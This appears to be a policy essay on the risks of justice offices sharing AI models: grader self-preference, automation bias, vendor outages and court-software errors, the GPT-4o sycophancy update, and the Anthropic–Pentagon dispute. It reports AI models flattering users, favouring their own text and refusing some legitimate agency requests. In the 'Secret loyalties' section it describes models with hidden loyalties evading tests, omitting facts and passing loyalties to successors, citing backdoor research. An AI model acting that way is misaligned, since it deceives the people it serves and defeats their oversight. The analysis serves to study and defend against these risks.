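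Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models' written answers to a difficult general test were right. A Qwen model from Alibaba judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a stronger Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. All nine graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for those models' accuracy. Using a grader from a different company therefore did not guarantee an independent opinion.

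It takes some care to separate this favouritism from good judgement. A model that ranks its own answers first may simply have written the best ones, a confusion that *Beyond the Surface* (2025) finds in existing measures of the bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with it by comparing how different graders ranked the same answer. They had eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The measure of bias for an answer was:

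*Self-preference = average rank from the seven other models − rank from the model that wrote it*

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. For example, a model that ranked its own answer third when the others ranked it fourth on average would have a self-preference of one place. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for one of Alibaba's models to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other models also rated Opus highly, so its self-preference was 0.97 places.

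Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias, which fell slightly when the researchers revealed them. The models seem to respond to something in the text itself, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether a model's ranking of its own work was less medically accurate than the other models' rankings.

A model's preference for its own text extends to text from other models in its family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), graders from four open-weight families marked text from other models in their own family and from rival families, but never their own. They gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than graders from other families gave the same answers. Familiarity seems to explain much of this. Text from the same family was about twice as predictable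 to the grader, token by token, and allowing for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%. The make-up of the grading panel changed 18.5% of the results compared with a panel balanced across families.

The size of the effect varies too much to assume a figure for any particular product. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) reports that all four graders favoured their own family's handling of customer complaints, with GPT-5 doing so least. In the medical study, OpenAI's models were the most biased. Differences in task, model version or measurement method could explain the discrepancy.

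### Legal arguments before an AI judge

No published study seems to have tested directly whether a model favours legal arguments it wrote itself. The closest is *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), which used 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. The original judges had disagreed in each case, so a competent lawyer could plausibly have argued either side. Four models wrote arguments for each party. Twenty set-ups of various models then decided the cases in 24,000 trials, with the advocate models randomly assigned to the two sides.

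The choice of advocate affected every AI judge's rulings. The stronger advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63% to more than 90% of the time. The merits of the cases cannot explain these results, because each advocate argued both sides.

Three of the four advocate models also sat as judges, but Suttle and Lillis do not report whether they favoured their own arguments. The published code and data might allow someone to find out. One result suggests that AI judges share preferences that lawyers do not. The judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, even though four of the 20 judge set-ups ran on other OpenAI models. Neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last, but they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are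 not a reliable standard.

If self-preference carries over to legal argument, it could push more offices towards one vendor. *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* warns that the bias could favour people who use the same AI system as the evaluator. A lawyer who knew that a court's software summarised briefs with an OpenAI model would then have a reason to write hers with one. A public defender whose office could not afford that model would be at a disadvantage unrelated to her client's case, and equality of arms is meant to prevent that kind of inequality.

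### People who defer to the model

In criminal courts, people still make the decisions, and an attentive person can catch an error that every model misses. How much protection this gives depends on how often people check the evidence themselves instead of relying on the model's output.

Suppose the prosecutor, defender and judge share a model that misses one error in ten. Each official checks the original evidence in half of all cases and misses one error in ten when they do. If the model misses an error, the probability that each official also misses it is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1), or 0.55. The chance that the model and all three officials miss it is 0.1 × 0.55³, or about 1 in 60, compared with 1 in 10 for the model alone. If each official checks only one case in ten, the chance rises to about 1 in 13. These figures assume that the three decide independently whether to check. A report that looks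 convincing to one of them will probably look convincing to the others, so the true chance of a missed error is higher.

Some of the clearest evidence that people defer to AI comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to less than 50%. A junior prosecutor reading AI summaries could plausibly defer in the same way, though nobody has shown this.

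Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), however, found that when Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in setting bail, they changed their decisions at first, then drifted back to their old habits. Judges can ignore a score and set bail as they did before. An AI summary of 12 hours of video is harder to ignore, because the alternative is to watch the video. People may therefore defer more to tools that replace reading than to tools that offer advice.

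Good writing can make errors harder to spot. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. None passed the part that required a written judgment, and the best, GPT-4.1, scored 37 out of 100. Yet the examining committee observed that the strongest models' failed judgments could look professionally drafted to a non-expert. Marks from another language model also differed substantially from the committee's. Today's models are much more capable, so the scores are out of date, but a reviewer may now find errors harder to notice because the text around them is correct.

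The design of a system also affects how closely people check it. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) quotes the American Arbitration Association's technology chief as saying that its AI Arbitrator is meant "to let the AI lead" while a human reviews and validates the output. An arbitrator who starts from a finished analysis has to find a reason to depart from it, without first having had to form a view from the documents. Suttle also mentions a Quebec court that annulled an arbitration award which appeared to be largely the work of AI, so in that case a later check by a human court did work. These examples do not show how often arbitrators or judges accept an AI draft, and there seems to be no good study of that.

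### The case for using the same model everywhere

Algorithmic monoculture, the use of the same or closely related algorithms by many decision-makers, also has defenders. The legal argument for it starts from the principle that courts should treat like cases alike. Two people who commit the same offence in neighbouring towns can now receive different sentences because they had different judges. If both judges used the same model, their decisions might become more similar.

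Experiments give this argument some support. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of test cases and human judges in 52%. The experiment counted any departure from the law as an error, even one made to avoid an unfair result. In *Judge AI* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, a model followed precedent more closely than human judges did and behaved much like a group of students. The researchers left open whether this made it a better or worse judge.

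Buying one model for every courtroom would not by itself ensure that like cases are treated alike. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order in which they presented the two sides, between 11% and 58% of decisions changed, depending on the model. For the large commercial models, the range was 11% to 18%. A court could reduce this problem by running every case in both orders and having a person review any case where the results conflict.

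The economists Peng and Garg (2024), whose theory Kim and colleagues summarise and test, make a different argument for uniformity. If all employers use the same algorithm, the applicants it favours receive several offers and can choose the job they like best. The number of jobs stays the same, so roughly as many people are hired as before, and on average they get jobs they like better. Uniformity also reduces the advantage of people who have time to send out many applications, because each extra application adds less to their chance of being hired.

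The results of Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market with 60 applicants and 30 employers matched both predictions. When all employers used one model, applicants who found work got jobs they had ranked higher. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find work under that single model, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose at random. Employers did worst with a single shared model and best with the latest models from several companies, which were highly accurate and somewhat varied.

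Creel and Hellman (2022) and Bommasani and colleagues (2022) worry that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the same person can lose every opportunity for the same bad reason. An applicant can usually bear one employer's arbitrary mistake if the next employer doesn't repeat it. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer picked a model at random from 20, about 20% got none, and if every employer used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of these rejections were presumably fair, because the applicants were unsuited to the job.

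The benefit to applicants does not apply to criminal justice, because it depends on people choosing among offers and on someone else getting the job that a rejected applicant loses. A defendant does not choose among several acquittals, and one person's wrongful conviction does not help another innocent person. The objection applies much better, because the police, the prosecutor, the defender and the judge all deal with the same defendant. If a model repeatedly misunderstands a regional accent, it may get a suspect's words wrong in the police report, in the summary that supports the charge and in the defender's search for contrary evidence. It may also make the same errors with other suspects who have that accent.

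Consistency and independence are compatible, however, because they concern different offices. Treating like cases alike is a reason for judges to apply the same standards as other judges, but not for a defender to use the same model as the judge or the prosecutor. A justice system could give all its judges one carefully tested tool and assign another vendor to the defence, so that someone is still looking for mistakes in the judges' tool.

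## How one fault or hidden change reaches every office

Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single event that disables several parts of a system at once, such as a flood that ruins both a power station's main pump and the backup in the same basement. The offices of a justice system act as backups for one another, but a fault at a vendor they share can disable them all or corrupt their work at the same time. This kind of failure is more sudden than the mistakes a shared model can repeat for years while everything seems to work.

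The harm depends partly on how soon someone notices the fault. Everyone knows within minutes when a service goes down, but a warrant wrongly listed as active looks like any other database entry, and officers may act on it for months.

### Outages, faulty updates and break-ins

If every office's software sends its requests to one company's servers, all the offices lose the service when those servers fail. Staff can go back to slower methods if someone still knows how. An officer can type her own report, but a court that relies on AI to prepare bail hearings may have to postpone some of them, leaving defendants in jail while they wait.

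A faulty update can cause the same kind of stoppage. In July 2024 one from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. A vendor that runs an AI model on its own servers can restore the old version much faster, but unless it releases updates in stages, a bad version can reach every customer at once.

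A company that holds files for police, prosecutors and defenders is a more attractive target for hackers than any one of those offices. *Tyler Technologies Settlement Resolves Data Breach Lawsuit Over March 2024 Cyberattack* reports that Tyler, a Texas company that sells software to courts and local governments, agreed to settle a lawsuit over a March 2024 breach, which accused it of failing to protect people's personal information. An intruder who altered records could do more damage to a justice system than one who copied them, because several offices might act on the false version before anyone checked it.

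### Cancelled warrants in Alameda County

Odyssey, Tyler's case management system for courts, is not AI, but it provides some of the best-documented examples of an error passing from one justice office to another. When a judge cancels a warrant or orders someone's release, a clerk enters the decision in Odyssey, and linked systems should pass it on to the police and the jail.

Alameda County, California, replaced a 1970s system with Odyssey on 1 August 2016. The next month, four police officers arrested a 24-year-old man at his Fremont home on a warrant. Joh's *Wrongful Arrest by Software* recounts that the court had already dismissed the warrant, but Odyssey still listed it as active.

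Brendon Woods, the county's public defender, soon listed 26 affected cases and later 51. Some clients had spent days or weeks in jail after they should have been released. Others had been arrested on warrants that had already been cleared, or wrongly ordered to register as sex offenders.

The court admitted much of this. In KQED's *Alameda County Public Defender*, the court's executive officer, Chad Finke, blamed the mistaken warrants behind the false arrests on technical faults in the links between Odyssey and other county systems, and said technicians had largely fixed them. He attributed the late releases to a backlog of thousands of files, which built up because Odyssey's screens were too cumbersome for courtroom clerks to keep up. Finke apologised to the people who had spent extra time in jail.

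Tyler said it had repeatedly warned the court about technical issues and that the court switched before it was ready, according to KQED's *Alameda County Court Dispute With Software Vendor Escalates, Could Spark Litigation*. The company added that 15 California counties were using Odyssey in their criminal courts. Finke rejected Tyler's version, but said his main concern was whether the software suited such a busy criminal court, not whether it was full of bugs.

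No court decided who was at fault. Woods's office filed about 2,000 motions, and a judge rejected its demand that the court fix or stop using the software. The judge wrote that clerical errors "will occur regardless of the case management system" (reposted from Ars Technica in Low, 2017, *Judge Rules No Need To Fix Software That Incorrectly Resulted In Arrests*). That is true, but it doesn't address how many errors a system causes. A broken link between two databases can affect every warrant that passes through it, rather than the single case affected when a clerk misfiles a paper.

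### The Shelby County settlement

Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis, began using Odyssey in November 2016. Within weeks, people sued over late releases from the county jail. The plaintiffs said the county had ignored "dire warnings" about the change, according to Courthouse News.

Tyler Technologies (2016) replied that it knew of nobody who had stayed in jail longer because of Odyssey. It said that the county had launched six systems together, and that other vendors were responsible for the jail system and the links between systems. If that is right, the case shows the danger of connecting many systems at once as much as the danger of relying on one company.

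The lawsuit eventually named county officials and six companies, including Tyler. It ended in December 2021 with a $4.9 million settlement, $2.4 million of which went to the plaintiffs' legal fees and expenses. The county approved $2.45 million, half the total (Dries, *County Commission approves $2.45M settlement in jail tracking glitch lawsuit*). All the defendants denied liability, and under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, nobody may treat the settlement as an admission.

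By the order's estimate, the jail may have held about 3,500 people too long. By 19 November 2021, about six weeks before the deadline, the administrator had received 72 claims, worth at most $128,750 in total, and expected at least several hundred more.

The settlement also required the county to give people in jail a quicker way to report a mistake. Anyone who believes their release date has passed can file an emergency complaint, and if it qualifies, staff must start investigating within 72 hours. For a year, the county also had to send the sheriff, the prosecutor and the public defender a regular list of certain inmates so they could catch missed hearings. The complaint procedure is the better safeguard against a data error because it starts with a person who knows she should be free, while a list drawn from the jail's computer could repeat the computer's mistake.

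### North Carolina's eCourts

North Carolina signed a $100 million contract with Tyler in 2019 for a package called eCourts. It combined Odyssey with eWarrants, a new database that police use to look up warrants. The state launched eCourts in four counties in February 2023.

Timia Chaplin's case shows how a failure to pass an update between the two products could lead to an arrest. According to the plaintiffs' *Complaint* (2023), a court dismissed the charges against her on 16 March and Odyssey marked the case as resolved, but the update never reached eWarrants. Police arrested her again on 9 April on the old warrant, and at a traffic stop about a week later an officer told her that it was still active. Tyler supplied both products, so buying from one company had not guaranteed that updates would pass between them.

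Paulino Castellanos, the complaint's other named plaintiff, was in jail in Lee County when staff, who were digitising files for the launch, could not find his file. His lawyer needed five days to get a bond hearing. Castellanos then spent another eight days in jail, reportedly because no electronic monitoring device was available. The complaint blames eCourts for the whole delay, but the software may have had little to do with the last eight days.

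In the state's own records, court officials logged more than 573 software defects in about ten weeks and said they had to resolve several before expanding further. The total includes minor configuration issues and does not show how many defects led to an arrest. Court officials described the problems as normal for such a large project.

The roll-out also seems to have contributed. Eight days before the system reached Mecklenburg County, the chief district judge warned of a problem in the link between eWarrants and Odyssey, according to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet. The county went ahead, and within four days the jail had held 66 people too long, according to a later court order. The plaintiffs also accused the sheriff of failing to train his deputies on the software.

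Tyler argued that human error caused many of the problems. According to Law360's *CHAPLIN et al v. ROWE et al*, Tyler maintained in April 2025 that the system "works as designed" and that, as a mere vendor, it was not responsible for how customers used the system.

Weeks earlier, the federal judge William Osteen had refused to dismiss the claims against Tyler. He ruled that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged negligence but did not find that Tyler was negligent. Carolina Journal's *Judge allows eCourts lawsuit to proceed against vendor, Mecklenburg sheriff* quotes his warning that even his view of whether Tyler owed the plaintiffs a duty of care was "preliminary".

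The plaintiffs dropped their claims against the court officials after a state Supreme Court ruling extended clerks' immunity. Osteen dismissed the claims against the Wake County sheriff, who had immunity for carrying out warrants. The state's lawyers had argued that jailing someone on a warrant that looks valid does not by itself violate the constitution. When offices share a record, each can say it reasonably relied on what another entered. The person in jail may then have nobody to sue except the vendor, which can say it only supplied the software.

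Tyler and the plaintiffs settled in September 2026, subject to a judge's approval (Hewlett, 2026, *The eCourts Legal Saga May Be Over*). Tyler admitted no wrongdoing but will create a fund for people who were wrongfully arrested or detained, potentially hundreds of them. *The Company That Built eCourts Will Pay North Carolinians for Problems* (Hewlett, 2026) describes one of them, Kevin Spruill. Officers arrested him three times in 2023 on a warrant they had already served, and each time he needed hours to convince them that the system was wrong. The settlement does not cover the Mecklenburg sheriff, and the claims against him were still pending in June 2026, according to The Assembly.

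The state stayed with Tyler while the lawsuit continued. In 2024 it extended the contract by five years but cut more than $6 million from the original cost, Carolina Journal reported. Prosecutors had asked for a pause in the expansion. Ryan Boyce, the state's court administration director, answered that the old mainframes used 1959 technology and were a greater risk every day they stayed in service. He may have been right, since paper files had their own errors, but there seems to be no public count of wrongful arrests before and after eCourts that would show whether he was.

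### When a model's behaviour changes overnight

Chaplin's lawyer could prove the warrant was wrong by pointing to the judge's order. A change in an AI model's behaviour is harder to prove, because there is no official version of what a summary it wrote should have contained.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later. According to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, ChatGPT had 500 million active users, and free users got the old version back before paying users.

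OpenAI had not intended this effect, so it could not have warned anyone. In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) notes that the company traced the problem to changes in training, including a new use of people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also admitted that it had not specifically tested for sycophancy before release.

In a justice system, such a change would affect opposing offices in different ways. A detective who asked whether her evidence supported an arrest would be more likely to hear that it did. A defender who asked whether his weak motion might succeed would also get encouragement. Both would lose some of the criticism that might have stopped them making a mistake, even though the model would favour neither side.

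In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. The change required Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, which xAI said broke its rules. The company promised to publish the instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review. Nobody had to retrain the model, so one person could change its answers to everyone who used the bot.

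OpenAI and xAI acted within days, after many users had complained in public. A subtler change in a police product might last much longer. If a model started to resolve unclear speech in the officer's favour slightly more often, each report would still look reasonable, and few people outside the case would read it. There appears to be no public example of such a change affecting the work of a police force, prosecutor or court, but few offices seem to run the repeated tests that would reveal one.

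A buyer can protect itself to some extent by staying on one version of a model. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT ran a custom version of GPT-4o, which had received five major updates since its launch. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can usually choose a dated version that stays the same until the company retires it. A court product built on a dated version would probably have avoided the sycophantic update. But the product's seller can still change the instructions given to the model. The buyer also has to know which model it is using, and Sargeant could not establish this for most UK justice tools.

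### Secret loyalties

Someone could also deliberately give a model a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its declared user. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar compare such a model to a human spy, who seems to work for one institution while advancing another's interests. They focus mainly on a small group using AI to seize a state, mostly through the armed forces, but much of their argument also applies to civilian offices.

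Several things would have to go wrong for a hidden loyalty in a model to affect these offices. Someone with enough control over the model's training would have to want to build in the loyalty, and do so without honest colleagues noticing. The model would have to pass both the developer's tests and the buyer's. Offices would then have to give it enough work, with little enough checking, for the loyalty to matter. Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely beneficiary is a senior executive at the AI company, though it could also be an official, an employee or a foreign government.

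They expect secrecy to become easier as AI takes over building AI. An executive could instruct AI systems to do things that human engineers might refuse to do or report. Those systems could then pass the loyalty to the next generation of models. Inspecting the final product might come too late, because the models that helped build it were already disloyal.

Sharing a model increases the danger because, as Forethought puts it, a whole AI workforce could come from just a few compromised systems. Suppose a model is secretly loyal to a businessman whom the police suspect of fraud. When the police use it to summarise seized emails, it could leave out his name. A prosecutor using a different company's model might still find the name, but if the prosecutor, the defender and the judge all use the disloyal model, every summary could omit him, and their agreement would look like confirmation. With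 human staff, the businessman would have to corrupt someone in each office and rely on all of them to keep quiet.

Ordinary testing would probably miss a loyalty this narrow. If it affected one case in 100,000, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen cases would have about a 1% chance of including one of them. Testers could improve their odds by guessing whom the model might protect, but they would have many names to try.

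In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. The experiment does not show that someone could secretly put such behaviour into a product used by millions, because the researchers controlled the whole process and were not hiding anything from their colleagues. Davidson and his colleagues judged in April 2025 that doing so secretly would be very difficult, because creating hidden behaviour had taken a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was basic and easy to discover. AI does much more of the development work now, so that judgment may be out of date.

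Finding a model's hidden aim seems to depend on how much access investigators have. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. This was a small test, with four teams and one model, but a county that rents AI through a vendor's website also can only ask the model questions.

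There is no public evidence that any commercial model has a secret loyalty. The Grok episode shows a much cruder version of the risk, since someone at the company was evidently able to change a model's political answers without approval. Users noticed because Grok raised the subject where it didn't belong. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI developers audit their models for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Buying from several companies would give another office a chance to notice what a disloyal model left out, though it would not reveal the disloyalty by itself.

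### Whether one large vendor is safer

There is a good case for choosing one large, well-funded vendor. It can afford specialists who look for weaknesses full-time, which a small supplier of court software may not be able to do. It can also fix a fault for every office at once. A county with five small vendors has to wait until the slowest has fixed its software, and hackers can look for the vendor with the poorest security.

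Connections between different companies' products can fail too. The North Carolina complaint cites Marion County, Indiana, where the sheriff bought jail software that was incompatible with Odyssey. This allegedly kept more than 13,400 people in jail for over 12 hours after a release order or bond payment. That is several times the number in Shelby County, although many of the delays may have been short.

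Size does not guarantee good security, however. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret code that proves a login is genuine. They used that one key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. Microsoft missed the intrusion, and the State Department discovered it by checking its own logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented it.

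A calculation helps to show when one vendor is better. Suppose a large vendor's service fails on 1% of days, stopping the police, the prosecutor, the defender and the court together, while four smaller vendors each fail on 2% of days, independently of one another.

| | One large vendor | Four smaller vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Days a year when at least one office is down | about 4 | about 28 |
| Days a year when all four are down | about 4 | almost never |

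If a case can move forward only when every office is working, the large vendor is clearly better, with about 4 lost days a year instead of 28. Scheduling and file sharing work roughly this way. The second row of the comparison makes the smaller vendors look better than it should, because they may all rent space from the same cloud company and fail together.

The result reverses when the offices are supposed to catch one another's errors. If the failure is a wrong record or a slanted summary instead of an outage, one office with an accurate version may be enough to stop a wrongful arrest, so the risk depends on how often all four are wrong at the same time. A large vendor's faster repairs help less here, because the vendor can't fix an error that nobody has noticed.

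## What happens when the company or a government cuts off the service

A large vendor may be less likely than a small one to have an accidental outage, but the company or a government can also cut off the service on purpose. Perhaps nobody would then be working to restore it, as the vendor would after an accident, and whoever ordered the cut-off may want something before the service returns.

### Who can stop a service, and what they can demand

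The vendor has the most direct control. It can refuse to renew a contract, retire a model, forbid some uses in its terms, or ask for more money to continue the service.

A vendor's model can also limit a service without ending it, by refusing some requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. Police work involves many requests that a commercial model might classify as dangerous. A detective who needs a summary of messages about making a bomb could be refused in the same way, even though nobody at the company had decided to obstruct her.

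A vendor's home government can forbid it to serve a particular customer, usually through sanctions. The government might use that power to make a foreign court drop an investigation. It can also sometimes compel a company to keep supplying a service.

The customer's own government can also order an office to stop using a product, even if the office and the vendor both want to continue. A president or governor could use the order to make the vendor drop its conditions, or to pressure an office that is supposed to be independent, such as a public defender's.

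If the vendor runs out of money, a bankruptcy court helps decide which customers keep their service and on what terms.

The strength of a threat depends on how much the office would suffer and for how long. Leaving aside the cost of the move itself:

*Largest demand worth accepting = weekly cost of going without × weeks until a replacement works × chance that the threat is real*

Suppose a vendor threatens to cut off a court's software unless the court pays. Without the software, the court would spend an extra $200,000 a week on overtime and postponed hearings, and it would need ten weeks to install a replacement. If the vendor is certain to carry out the threat, the court would be better off paying anything up to $2 million. If the chance is only one in four, that figure drops to $500,000. A court that could switch in two weeks would have little reason to pay more than $400,000, even if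 the cutoff were certain. Being able to switch quickly also weakens a threat meant to get a prosecution dropped, though that demand has no dollar value.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's models were the first to run on the military's classified networks, according to Toh and Mullins' *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. A month later GSA, the government's purchasing agency, announced that Anthropic would offer its government models to all three branches, including the judiciary.

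Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

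Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a term for suppliers that might sabotage or disrupt government systems, and stop it from working with any federal agency. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

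Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed six months for agencies such as the Defense Department to phase it out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He also told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March.

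Most of the threats in this dispute came from the customer. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth could threaten to leave because, as he told Amodei, he had many other vendors. A county that depended on one company would be in a much weaker position and could not use the Defense Production Act to keep the service running.

OpenAI announced within hours that its models would replace Claude on classified networks. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but later had to amend its agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then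 added limits on surveillance after criticism from its staff and the public. The Pentagon also expanded its work with Google and xAI.

### How long the removal took

Many civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. GSA removed Anthropic's models from USAi, the government's AI platform, on the day of Trump's order. The Department of Homeland Security used firewalls to block its staff from Anthropic's tools. The health department had already announced that it would disable Claude when, on 2 March, it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been more useful to find out what depended on Claude before switching it off. By October the department was arguing that only Claude could meet its needs.

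The military took much longer. On 17 March its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the military would need more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which sorts intelligence and suggests targets. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites a Washington Post report that Claude remained important to the Iran campaign after the ban. Palantir, a data analysis company, owns Maven and licenses it to the military, so replacing the model meant changing another company's product.

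The Pentagon planned to remove all of Anthropic's products by the end of August. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using them, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story. 정 says the removal ran about two months late because so many systems contained Claude, but the BBC's report came only five weeks after the deadline. Later in October, Toh and Mullins wrote that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. They support this with links to reports from March, so 정's account is better evidence.

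Claude was also built into other products that federal agencies already used. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, list Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock, a service that offers several companies' models. They add that programmers had used Claude to write software, and nobody can reliably tell afterwards which parts it wrote. That is a problem for anyone trying to remove every trace of a supplier, but the finished software keeps working without the model.

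The contrast between the agencies suggests that justice staff who use a chatbot for drafting could probably lose it in a day with only minor inconvenience. Removing a model that sorts evidence inside another company's platform could take months, even for a customer as powerful as the Pentagon.

Hegseth's instruction to contractors could have spread the cut-off to customers with no connection to the dispute. A company that sold software to both the military and county courts would have had to stop doing business with Anthropic altogether. The courts could then have lost any features that ran on Claude. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions.

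### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's instruction and the label under the older law. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend the label under the newer one. The court weighed possible financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

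Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also said the department was free to choose another AI vendor. A week later, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was not entirely aligned on Anthropic.

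The appeals court upheld the other label by two votes to one on 25 September. The newer law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that any person will manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deception and sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

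The two courts also viewed Anthropic's ability to switch Claude off differently. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not view, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have no way to switch Claude off, but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military could not keep using old versions forever. A customer with its own installed copy is safe from a sudden shutdown, but it still depends on the company for the next version.

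On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). No decision appears to have followed by early December. For now, the military can exclude Claude, but the wider federal ban is not in force.

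The 2018 law could matter to prosecutors too, because it gives a similar power to the heads of other executive agencies, including the attorney general, who runs the Justice Department.

### Who should decide what a model may do

The Pentagon argues that elected governments set military policy and a supplier should not be able to overrule them. Emil Michael, who led its negotiations, said the rules could not be "in the hands of one private company". He also had practical worries. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also described an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection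 to that use.

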